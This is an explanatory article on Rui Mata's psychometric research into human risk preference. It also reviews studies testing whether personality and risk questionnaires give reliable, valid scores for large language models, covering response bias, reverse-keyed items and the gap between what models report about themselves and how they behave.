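# Rui Mata and the validity of psychological tests for large language models

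## Mata's human studies of risk preference and what counts as measurement

Rui Mata is a professor of psychology at the University of Basel, where he heads the Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences and studies how people perceive and respond to risk. He trained in Lisbon and at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and became a professor in Basel in 2014, according to *Risk-taking from a psychological perspective*, a short portrait by the University of Basel. Much of his research concerns the dozens of tests that psychologists and economists use to measure a person's willingness to take risks, which range from one-line questions to computer games with cash prizes. Mata and his co-authors examined whether the results of these tests are interchangeable, as researchers have often treated them.

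The same check matters for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers now give these models personality and risk questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A model asked to rate itself from 0 to 10 will usually return a number, but the number may not mean anything. Human research on risk is a useful source of standards because many of its tests did badly even though they looked reasonable. Other researchers have since given LLMs a large battery of tests that Mata helped to build.

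### Reliability, stability and validity

Risk preference means a respondent's general willingness to take risks. Calling it a trait adds the claim that it is stable over time and consistent across situations and ways of measuring it. That claim might be false. A person's willingness to take risks could differ between investing and skiing, or change from one day to the next.

Suppose 200 people take two tests of risk preference. The first is a self-report, in which respondents describe themselves. They rate ten statements, such as "I enjoy taking risks", from 0 to 10. The second is a behavioral task, which infers risk preference from choices. In this lottery task, each person chooses twenty times between a safe sum (50 euros, say) and a gamble (an even chance of 120 euros or nothing). The score is the number of gambles they pick.

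Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is systematic. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, 80 percent of the variance among the 200 scores comes from consistent differences between people, and the rest comes from noise such as misread items, passing moods and slips of the finger. Researchers have to estimate this share because they can't observe it directly.

One estimate uses a single sitting. Internal consistency is how strongly the answers to the items of one test correlate, and the usual summary is Cronbach's alpha. For items on a common scale, alpha depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

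alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Twenty lottery choices with an average correlation of only 0.1 still give 0.69, so a long test can have a respectable alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. A high alpha also doesn't show why the items correlate.

The other estimate requires testing people twice. If the 200 people return after six months, the correlation between their first and second scores measures how stable their rank order is over time. The correlation would still be perfect if everyone became exactly one point more cautious. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, illustrate this with intelligence, where people keep their rank for decades although a sleepless night can lower anyone's score. A low retest correlation is harder to interpret than a high one, since either noise or real change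 could have produced it.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of what is supposedly the same trait. In the example, people with high questionnaire scores should also pick more gambles. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behavior or outcomes outside the test, such as who will own shares in five years. Reliability doesn't guarantee either kind of validity, since shoe size is very stable on retest but would be a very poor measure of risk preference.

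All these quantities describe differences within a group of respondents. If all 200 people gave identical answers, there would be no variance to divide into signal and noise, so the test's reliability in that group would be undefined, even if each person answered consistently.

### Two tribes

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach described two streams in the discipline. Experimental psychologists vary a situation and watch what people do. Correlational psychologists study how people differ, often with questionnaires. *Risk Preference*, a talk abstract from the University of Lausanne, calls these streams "tribes" and says they are still separate in research on risk, where the experimental tribe uses lotteries and the correlational tribe uses rating scales.

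Economists have tended to trust behavioral tasks because real money is at stake, whereas anybody can tick "very willing to take risks" without risking any money, which economists call "cheap talk". Psychologists can reply that a rating draws on years of a person's conduct, and a lottery task on only a few minutes of it. Mata and colleagues argue that the disagreement should be settled with data, which requires giving both kinds of test to the same people.

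The data also support dividing self-reports into propensity and frequency measures. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or driving. In frequency measures, they report how often they do specific risky things, for example how many cigarettes they smoke a day or how many drinks they have a week.

### Thirty-nine measures in one day

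Frey, Pedroni, Mata and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, put 1,507 healthy adults between 20 and 36 through a daylong session in Basel or Berlin. The session yielded 39 measures of risk taking, of which 22 were propensity measures, nine came from behavioral tasks and eight were frequency measures. The eight tasks included several kinds of lottery and a game in which players pump up a simulated balloon, and all but one paid real money.

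The 39 measures correlated only weakly, although they should have correlated well if they all captured one trait. After controlling for age, sex and study center, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.06 between propensity measures and behavioral tasks, and 0.08 among the tasks. Propensity measures correlated with each other at 0.20 on average, which is also modest, though these scales deliberately covered different areas of life. Participants filled in the questionnaires one after another, which may have raised that figure a little, but they also did the tasks in a block, and the correlations among tasks were still low.

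Frey and colleagues then ranked every participant on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the measures were perfectly consistent, these averages would spread evenly from first to last, and if the ranks were random, they would cluster in the middle. The averages from the behavioral tasks were distributed almost as they would be if the ranks were random, while those from the propensity measures fell between the two extremes.

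To look for a common core, the researchers fitted a bifactor model, a tool from intelligence research. It splits the score on each measure into a part due to one general factor, a part due to a narrower factor shared by a few measures, and a remainder. They found a general factor, which they called R. It explained part of the scores on many of the propensity measures and on frequency measures such as smoking, but little or nothing in the behavioral tasks. Answers to a single question about general willingness to take risks correlated with R at 0.57.

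Frey and colleagues had to leave one gambling questionnaire out of the model. Across the other 38 measures, the factors together explained 31 percent of the variance. R accounted for 61 percent of that explained variance, or roughly a fifth of the total. Comparable models explain about 50 percent of the variance in intelligence tests. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures that met a stricter criterion, the variance explained rose to 53 percent, but none of those measures was a behavioral task. The comparison with "major psychological traits" in the paper's title holds for self-reports.

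Six months later 109 of the Berlin participants took the whole battery again. Retest correlations averaged 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioral tasks. The correlation for R was 0.85. Pooling many measures should produce some of that stability, since their errors partly cancel. But Frey and colleagues point out that a narrower factor behind the lottery tasks also pooled several measures and gained little stability from it.

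A test can look stable because everyone gives the same answer, so the researchers checked how much scores varied between people. Relative to the average score, people differed about as much on the tasks as on the propensity measures, but the differences on the tasks persisted less over six months.

### The same question across 57 samples

Results from one battery in two cities could be due to the particular tests or the young participants. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used raw data from long-running surveys to assemble 358 measures of risk preference from 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents. Mata was the senior author.

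Surveys repeat their questions at very different intervals, so a plain average of retest correlations would mix noise with real change. The researchers used a model that separates the two. It predicts the retest correlation after t years as

r(t) = reliability × [change × (s^t − 1) + 1]

Here "change" is the proportion of the reliable variance that can change, and s is how much of that part persists from one year to the next. When the interval is zero, the bracket equals one, so the correlation equals the reliability. With invented values of 0.6 for reliability, 0.5 for change and 0.9 for s, the correlation falls from 0.6 to about 0.40 over ten years.

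The estimated reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. Among frequency measures, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Even investment tasks, the most reliable of the behavioral tasks, reached only 0.33. Longer tests are normally more reliable, but the tasks scored lower even though most combined many trials and most of the self-reports were single questions.

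The average correlations between measures, by type, compare as follows with those from the earlier study.

| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Frequency with frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Task with task | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Propensity with task | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Frequency with task | 0.03 | 0.02 |

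In both columns, propensity measures agree best with one another, and tasks agree little with either kind of self-report. The fourth row is hard to reconcile with R, however, because in the larger dataset people's stated willingness to take risks had almost no average relation to how often they reported doing risky things. Part of the reason may be that the measures covered different areas of life. Measures agreed better when they concerned the same area, and someone who smokes heavily may still be careful with a pension. Opportunity matters as well, since people without a car cannot drive dangerously. Bagaïni and colleagues are therefore more cautious than the 2017 paper, and conclude that existing measures do not give a coherent picture of a person's risk preference.

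### Why the gap does not discredit self-report

The gap between what people say on questionnaires and what they do in tasks counts against the questionnaires only if we assume that the tasks are the true measure. The questionnaires did better than the tasks on both stability and agreement. Mata and colleagues had found the same over longer periods. After five years, choices between lotteries correlated with the earlier choices at around 0.2, and self-reports at around 0.5. For the major personality traits, the correlation is about 0.6 over ten years.

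The tasks' weakness has decent explanations. Bagaïni (2023), in *Measuring Risk Preference*, a doctoral dissertation that Mata supervised, describes a "reliability paradox". Experimenters design tasks so that a manipulation changes everybody's behavior in the same direction, and a task that does this well is poor at measuring differences between people. Tasks also measure things other than risk preference. Mata and colleagues report that older adults can look more risk-seeking than younger ones when they have to learn from experience that a tempting option is a bad one. Hertwig, Wulff and Mata (2019), in *Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference*, review evidence that the format of a task matters too, with people choosing differently when they read the odds of a lottery than when they learn them by sampling outcomes.

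None of this proves that the questionnaires are accurate, because a person with a fixed but mistaken self-image would also give stable answers that agree across scales. R also extends to measures of how often people smoke and drink, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because those measures are self-reports too. Someone who likes to think of herself as careful may understate both her appetite for risk and her drinking. Better evidence has to come from sources other than the respondent. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on impulsivity, a neighboring trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who knew the respondent, compared with about 0.1 for behavioral tasks.

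Official records are better still. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, gave four rating questions and four incentivized tasks to 4,282 Dutch adults and linked the answers to government registers of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. They also asked about handwashing and distancing during the pandemic, for seven outcomes in all. Each rating question was related to at least six of them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments, against a base rate of 30 percent. No task was related to more than three outcomes, and the links were mostly small.

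This is good evidence that the ratings correspond to what people actually do. It doesn't quite show prediction, because the register data date from January 2020 and the questions were asked later, in May and June. A self-employed person may well report a taste for career risk *because* she is self-employed. Mata and colleagues had complained in 2018 that few studies measured risk preference first and objective outcomes later, and Bagaïni and colleagues still found little work on predictive validity.

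Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports are stable because people answer them by recalling episodes from their own lives, and they recall the same episodes for different questions. If so, this explanation applies only to respondents who have such episodes to recall.

### Could noise be hiding the agreement?

A defender of the tasks has one more argument. Noisy tests cannot correlate strongly with anything, so perhaps questionnaires and tasks do measure the same trait and the noise conceals it. The arithmetic behind this is sound. Random error adds nothing to what two tests share, but it inflates the spread of scores on each, and a correlation divides the first by the second. The result is the attenuation formula:

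observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the lottery task. The observed correlation would be 0.6 times the square root of 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.34. A researcher would see two loosely related tests even though the underlying traits are fairly closely related.

The same formula can estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Dividing the 0.06 that Frey and colleagues observed by the square root of 0.68 × 0.46 gives about 0.11. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, and it is probably too high because real change over six months makes the tests look noisier than they are. For noise alone to shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.06, the tasks would need a reliability of about 0.015, but their average retest correlation was 0.46. Frey and colleagues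 made the correction pair by pair and found that correlations rose but the gap remained. For some of the tasks, the correction was so large that they chose not to build factors on the results.

The objection is stronger with the figures from Bagaïni and colleagues. Their tasks are noisier, and correcting the correlation of 0.15 for reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 gives 0.15 / √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.38. They also report that reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and infer that noise is not the main cause of the disagreement. That figure is limited evidence for their conclusion, because noise reduces a correlation in proportion to its true size. Where the true correlation is near zero, better reliability would barely change the observed one.

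Bokern and colleagues could test the objection directly because their participants took nearly every test in two versions. If the errors in the two versions are independent, a researcher can use one version to correct for measurement error in the other. This correction raised the correlations between rating questions and tasks from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. Even a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85 percent of the variance in one measure unrelated to the other. The correction had a much larger effect on the correlations among the three lottery tasks of similar design, which rose from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. Those tasks evidently measure something in common, most of which the rating questions don't measure.

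So noise hides a fair part of the agreement but cannot account for the gap. Even after the correction for noise, the tasks were related to at most three of the seven outcomes outside the laboratory. Bokern and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the 1,114 participants who had understood the tasks best. Three of the four tasks were then related to holding investments, but little else improved. Small stakes could still explain the weak results, since the top prize was 186 euros and only one participant in five stood to receive a payout.

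## Whether questionnaire scores from language models are reliable

Researchers usually give a language model a questionnaire one item at a time. Each prompt contains an instruction, a statement and the permitted answers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, for example, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and had them choose a letter from A for "strongly disagree" to E for "strongly agree".

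A chatbot with unrestricted output may respond to a questionnaire item with a paragraph instead of one of the options, so researchers force a choice. They can restrict the output to the permitted options, or they can choose the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Both methods produce an answer to every item, including items about human activities, such as "I like to go to parties".

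### The case for profiling models

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, made an early case for giving psychological tests to language models. They argued that models inevitably pick up traces of personality and values from the enormous amounts of human writing they are trained on, and that these could affect their output when, say, an employer uses a model to screen résumés. They used the word "traits" metaphorically. They tested relatives of BERT, an older kind of language model, and the six English-language models had similar profiles, all scoring high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. But the study assumed that models acquire traits, so the scores still needed checking.

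Serapio-García and colleagues assessed the reliability of questionnaire scores from 18 models, using the criteria that psychologists apply to human tests. They gave the models two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a 44-item inventory, which both measure the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset). Reliability describes differences within a group, so they needed many respondents per model. They took 50 short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues, including one by someone who works in an animal shelter, and told the model to answer in keeping with each. Combining these with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer options produced 1,250 simulated respondents.

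Reliability was very high for two mid-sized Google models trained to follow instructions, averaging in the mid to high 0.90s. For the largest Google model and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Models without instruction training did badly, and for three versions of Llama 2 that correlation was about zero. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), claims reliable and valid measurements only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

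A single model played all 1,250 respondents as characters, so a high alpha shows that the model plays them consistently. A model that reads about the animal shelter and then gives kind answers on both questionnaires has drawn a sensible inference from the description, but its answers without a description could still be arbitrary.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) shows that reliability depends greatly on the source of variation in the answers. With assigned personas, the average alphas of 11 models ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 over the Big Five, about as high as in people. When the researchers varied parameter settings instead, GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical answers each time and its alpha dropped to about zero.

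### Separating a trait from a response bias

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Such answers suggest a response bias, a tendency to favor one end of a scale, or one labeled option, regardless of the item's content.

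Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the difference between models comes from this bias. Mata is not an author, but Dirk Wulff belongs to the Basel center that Mata heads.

The researchers tested 56 instruction-trained models and counted each as one respondent. Forty-six were open models, which anyone can download, and ten were proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers gave every model the IPIP-NEO, for which they had archived answers from 20,993 people, and 24 instruments from the 2017 risk battery that Mata helped build (21 self-report scales and three behavioral tasks). They presented each item in a new conversation.

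The method relies on reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing indicates a *low* level of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. Meyer and colleagues describe an answer x as

x = m + k × (θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. It multiplies only the trait, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them all the same way. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average to the reverse-keyed ones, the estimates are

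trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on an anxiety scale from 1 to 5. Its average answers to forward items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are both 4, so its estimated trait is 3 + 0/2 = 3, the midpoint of the scale, and its bias is 8/2 − 3 = 1, one point toward the high end. In ordinary scoring, researchers subtract the answers to reverse-keyed items from 6, which gives the model a 4 on the forward items and a 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A researcher would therefore call the model anxious if they used only the forward items and calm if they used only the reverse-keyed ones.

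By contrast, a person who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and a bias of (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0. Flipping her reverse-keyed answers gives her a 4 on both halves of the test. A questionnaire with only forward items could not distinguish her from the model.

### What the 56 models did

F and R should correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait, and positively across respondents who differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues found the following correlations on the IPIP-NEO.

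| Trait | All 56 models | Without five models that never varied their answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlation ρ also gives the bias share, the part of the systematic differences between respondents that comes from bias rather than the trait. This share is (1 + ρ)/2 when there are enough items for the noise to average out. For neuroticism, it is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84 percent, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9 percent, in people. Across the five traits, the bias share was 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people.

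Among the open models, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues add that all the models look worse when compared with the average person, because averaging removes the random errors that inflate individual people's estimates. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since averaging also cancels out people's real but opposite biases. The truth probably lies between the two comparisons.

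Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias isn't simply the human habit of agreeing, or the eagerness to please that developers can train into chatbots. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in five models that answered questions about legal texts. In English, most of them were biased toward answering "no", even when the question was "Do you disagree?" and "no" meant agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

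### How a one-sided test produces a high alpha

Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias push answers in opposite directions. They measure it by the share of reverse-keyed items, which ranges from zero on a one-sided test to one half on a balanced test. They then asked whether this share predicts how consistent a test looks.

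A hypothetical example shows why it should. Suppose that models differ only in bias, so that one answers 4 to every item, another 2, and so on. On a test with ten forward items, every pair of items correlates perfectly across models, and alpha is 1. If five of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones and their scores are flipped, 20 of the 45 pairs have the same keying and still correlate at +1, but the 25 mixed pairs correlate at −1. The average correlation is then −0.11, and every model gets the same overall score of 3.

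The real models came close to this. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, the average correlation was about zero. Across all 29 instruments (24 for risk and one for each Big Five trait), the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. People were less consistent than models on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items and more consistent on balanced ones.

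The finding held for all ten prompting methods the researchers tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Models often handle negation badly, and reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", so Meyer and colleagues also repeated the personality analysis without such items. The correlations between F and R hardly changed.

Serapio-García and colleagues found high alphas on the IPIP-NEO, which response bias can't easily explain because the questionnaire is nearly balanced. Their models must have been responding to the content of the items in light of the persona in the prompt. When models answered the same questionnaire without a persona, the differences between them were mostly due to response bias.

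### Behavioral tasks

The same problem can arise in a task without a rating scale. In a lottery task, a model may tend to pick option B whatever B contains. If B is always the riskier gamble, the model's choices appear risk-seeking. A balanced task makes A the riskier gamble half the time.

Meyer and colleagues found that the tasks followed the same pattern as the self-reports. With balanced options, consistency fell to zero or below, and on one task alpha was −0.52. They note that tasks also did worse than self-reports in research on humans.

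This part of the evidence is more limited because it comes from only three tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option varied with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that took more risks to avoid losses, as people often do, would appear to favor a position. The standard procedure didn't suit the balloon game and other tests in which each step depends on earlier answers, so the researchers gave each model the recorded choices of the original human participants and measured its probabilities for the next choice.

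### How far the result reaches

Meyer and colleagues tested each model once, in its default state. This is reasonable because most people use chatbots that way, but it leaves open how personas would have affected the scores. They also set the "temperature" to zero, so that a model always gave its most probable answer. A model that assigned a 51 percent probability to 4 and 49 percent to 3 would therefore be scored as a 4. This probably matters little, because some of the ten ways of prompting used the probabilities themselves and gave similar results.

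Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about the most capable systems, and the researchers treat the results for that group as descriptive. They tested those models in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover models released later.

A more basic limit is that the bias share describes only differences between models. If all 56 models had a true agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and differed only slightly in bias, the correlation between F and R would be +1 and the bias share 100 percent, even though every model was strongly agreeable. The separate trait estimates for each model are more informative on this point. Most of them lie near the midpoint of the scale, but a moderately agreeable person would also score there. So the study gives strong evidence that these tests fail to distinguish models by trait, but much weaker evidence that any particular model has no trait. Meyer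 and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the tests or the models.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first examined the items of five Big Five inventories and found that the original human versions did not suit language models, but that reworded ones could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. This is compatible with the 81 to 90 percent reported by Meyer and colleagues, which is the share of the systematic variation between models that is bias, rather than a share of all the variation in scores.

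Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable in Zierahn and colleagues' data, with correlations of at least 0.92. This may be partly because instruction training shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. Under Meyer and colleagues' equation, this shift would not count as response bias, because the socially desirable answer is "agree" on some items and "disagree" on others. A model that always chose that answer would appear to have a strong trait.

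*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), by contrast, reports Big Five profiles that vary widely on every trait. However, response bias would also produce such variation, so the scores alone don't show what caused it.

### Why repeatable answers need not reflect a trait

The best evidence for stable profiles comes from repeated testing. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Most models answered very similarly each time. A classifier trained on four of the runs could identify which model had produced the answers in a fifth about 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When trained only on English answers, it could still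 identify the model for up to 78 percent of the Chinese ones.

Noise doesn't dominate these answers, but the retest correlations were obtained differently from those in the human studies. Frey and colleagues correlated scores across people, while Shao and colleagues correlated answers across the items *within* each model. A model that always answered 5, 2 and 4 to the same three items would get a perfect correlation even if those answers made no sense together. The human participants also came back after six months of ordinary life, whereas the models completed all five runs within about a week, with no memory of earlier answers. Repeating a prompt to an unchanged model mostly tests the randomness in its output.

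A model's answers could be repeatable for several reasons other than a trait. One is a fixed response bias, which Meyer and colleagues report is stable, especially within a single questionnaire. Another is memory of the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models tested had already learned common inventories, in some cases including the scoring rules. Such a model could reproduce a plausible profile from memory.

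Unlike most researchers, Shao and colleagues let models reply "N/A" when an item had no sensible meaning for an AI. After up to five attempts per item, 13 percent still had no usable answer. The rate was 38 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 percent for a small Google model. The pattern of missing answers alone, without any ratings, identified the model 67 to 78 percent of the time. A model that can't decline an item has to output a number even when it has no basis for one, such as when rating how much it likes parties. Some of the response bias may come from items like that.

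Repeatability also depends on keeping the prompt the same. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, shuffled the order of the questions 250 times and left earlier questions and answers visible to the model. Scores shifted even at temperature zero. Larger models' scores varied less, but even for models with more than 400 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the standard deviations were above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

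Models may still differ from one another in stable ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how exciting or how moral each word is, five times per word. They split the variation in ratings into a part that all models share, each model's general lean toward high or low numbers, its particular reaction to each word, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average. They were also coherent, since a model's unusual ratings on some scales helped to predict its unusual ratings on another. Because the method removes general response bias, this is better evidence of individuality than a repeatable questionnaire score. However, rating a word is not a self-report, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict anything else that a model does.

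## Whether a model's answers predict what it does

To check whether a person is as cautious as she says, researchers can look at her investments or ask her friends. They can check a language model's cautious questionnaire answers against its choices in a task or its replies to users.

The frequency measures used with people have no clear counterpart for models, because a model has no history of smoking or gambling to report. A developer could count a model's risky actions from its logs, but that would be a record of behavior, not a self-report, since the model normally can't see the logs. This leaves propensity measures and broader personality questionnaires to compare with behavior.

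Researchers can compare models' answers with their choices across many models, as human studies do across many people. They can also run a single model many times under slightly different settings and check whether the runs with more cautious answers also have more cautious choices. Someone who wants to pick a cautious model needs the comparison across models.

### Personality scores and behavior

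Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to goals. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then tested the models' risk taking, stereotyping, sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion) and two aspects of honesty about their own confidence. For most pairs of trait and test, they used research on humans to predict whether a higher score on the trait would go with a higher or lower result on the test. For example, extraverts should take more risks, and people with good self-regulation fewer.

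About 24 percent of the links between traits and tests were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent had the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82 percent of all links matched the human direction, but no other model was clearly above chance.

The researchers measured risk taking with the Columbia Card Task. They told each model that there were 32 face-down cards, that good cards won points, and that a bad card cost points and ended the game. The model then stated how many cards it would turn over. In the analysis of all the models, none of the six personality scores significantly predicted this number. Of the five scores with a clear prediction from human data, only agreeableness had the expected sign. Telling models to adopt a highly self-regulated persona raised their self-regulation scores but had no reliable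 effect on how many cards they chose.

The card task is a doubtful measure of a model's risk preference, however, because the prompt includes an instruction to maximize points, which has a correct answer. Suppose 31 cards win 10 points each and one card loses 105. After 20 good cards, 11 good ones and the bad one remain, so the next card gains (11 × 10 − 105) / 12, or about 0.4 points on average. After 21 good cards, the next one loses about 0.5 points on average. A model that did this calculation would answer 21 whatever its attitude to risk. The models had to reply with only a number, which left them no room to calculate, so their choices may partly reflect bad arithmetic.

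When Han and colleagues analyzed a single model, its scores differed only because they had changed the system prompt, the temperature or the random seed. The scores hardly varied, so they couldn't predict much about the model's behavior.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with other tests. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts. But the scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Response bias could cause such failures.

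### A questionnaire written for models

Another possibility is that human personality terms are the wrong vocabulary for models. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models each answered every item 30 times. The answers yielded five scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, verbosity and guardedness, which is roughly caution about ambiguous requests. All five had alphas of at least 0.93.

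Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three AI models rated all of the replies on the same five characteristics, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Across the 25 models, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

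Guardedness is the scale closest to caution, and it had the most reliable human ratings. Models' self-reports of guardedness correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation, because their reliability was 0.62 and, by the attenuation formula, an accurate questionnaire could have reached nearly 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

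Verbosity had the highest figure, 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12). With only 25 models, the intervals for single scales are wide (the one for boldness reaches 0.47), so the low average is more certain than the results for single scales.

Using only AI raters could have hidden part of the problem. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but at 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is only just significant, but it is a reason not to check one model's self-reports solely against another model's ratings.

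### Questions about a named behavior

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, from largely the same group as *The Personality Illusion*, makes the best defense of self-report, which is that researchers have been asking models the wrong questions. Broad traits predict specific acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. What people say they intend to do in a particular situation is a better predictor, correlating at about 0.47 with what they then do.

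The researchers therefore asked 11 models about the tasks themselves. For example, a model might rate how carefully it intended to flip cards in the card game, instead of how cautious it was in general. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings. Sometimes the task came in the same conversation as the questionnaire, with the model's answers still in its context, and sometimes in a new one. The correlations between answers and behavior, across runs of the same model, were as follows.

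| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk taking (card task) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the same-conversation average was 0.40, close to the human level. The Big Five traits reached at most 0.07 on the other three behaviors under the same conditions.

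The result for sycophancy depended entirely on the questionnaire and the task sharing a conversation. A language model continues the text it has been given, so once it has stated that it intends to stand by its own views, it is more likely to make a matching choice. Answering the questionnaire therefore changed the behavior it was meant to predict. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior was unrelated across the two settings (−0.02).

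Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, and the behavior correlated at 0.98 across the two settings. The link with self-report also persisted, but it was negative, so runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this from studies of people who try hard to suppress their biases, but anyone who took the answers at face value would have been misled.

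Self-reports predicted behavior only when the questions named the behavior and either the answers stayed visible during the task or the behavior depended on something more lasting than the prompt. Even then, the results varied a lot by model. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall, and Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning personas generally made the answers more consistent between conversations, but it gave none of the other nine models a clearly positive correlation.

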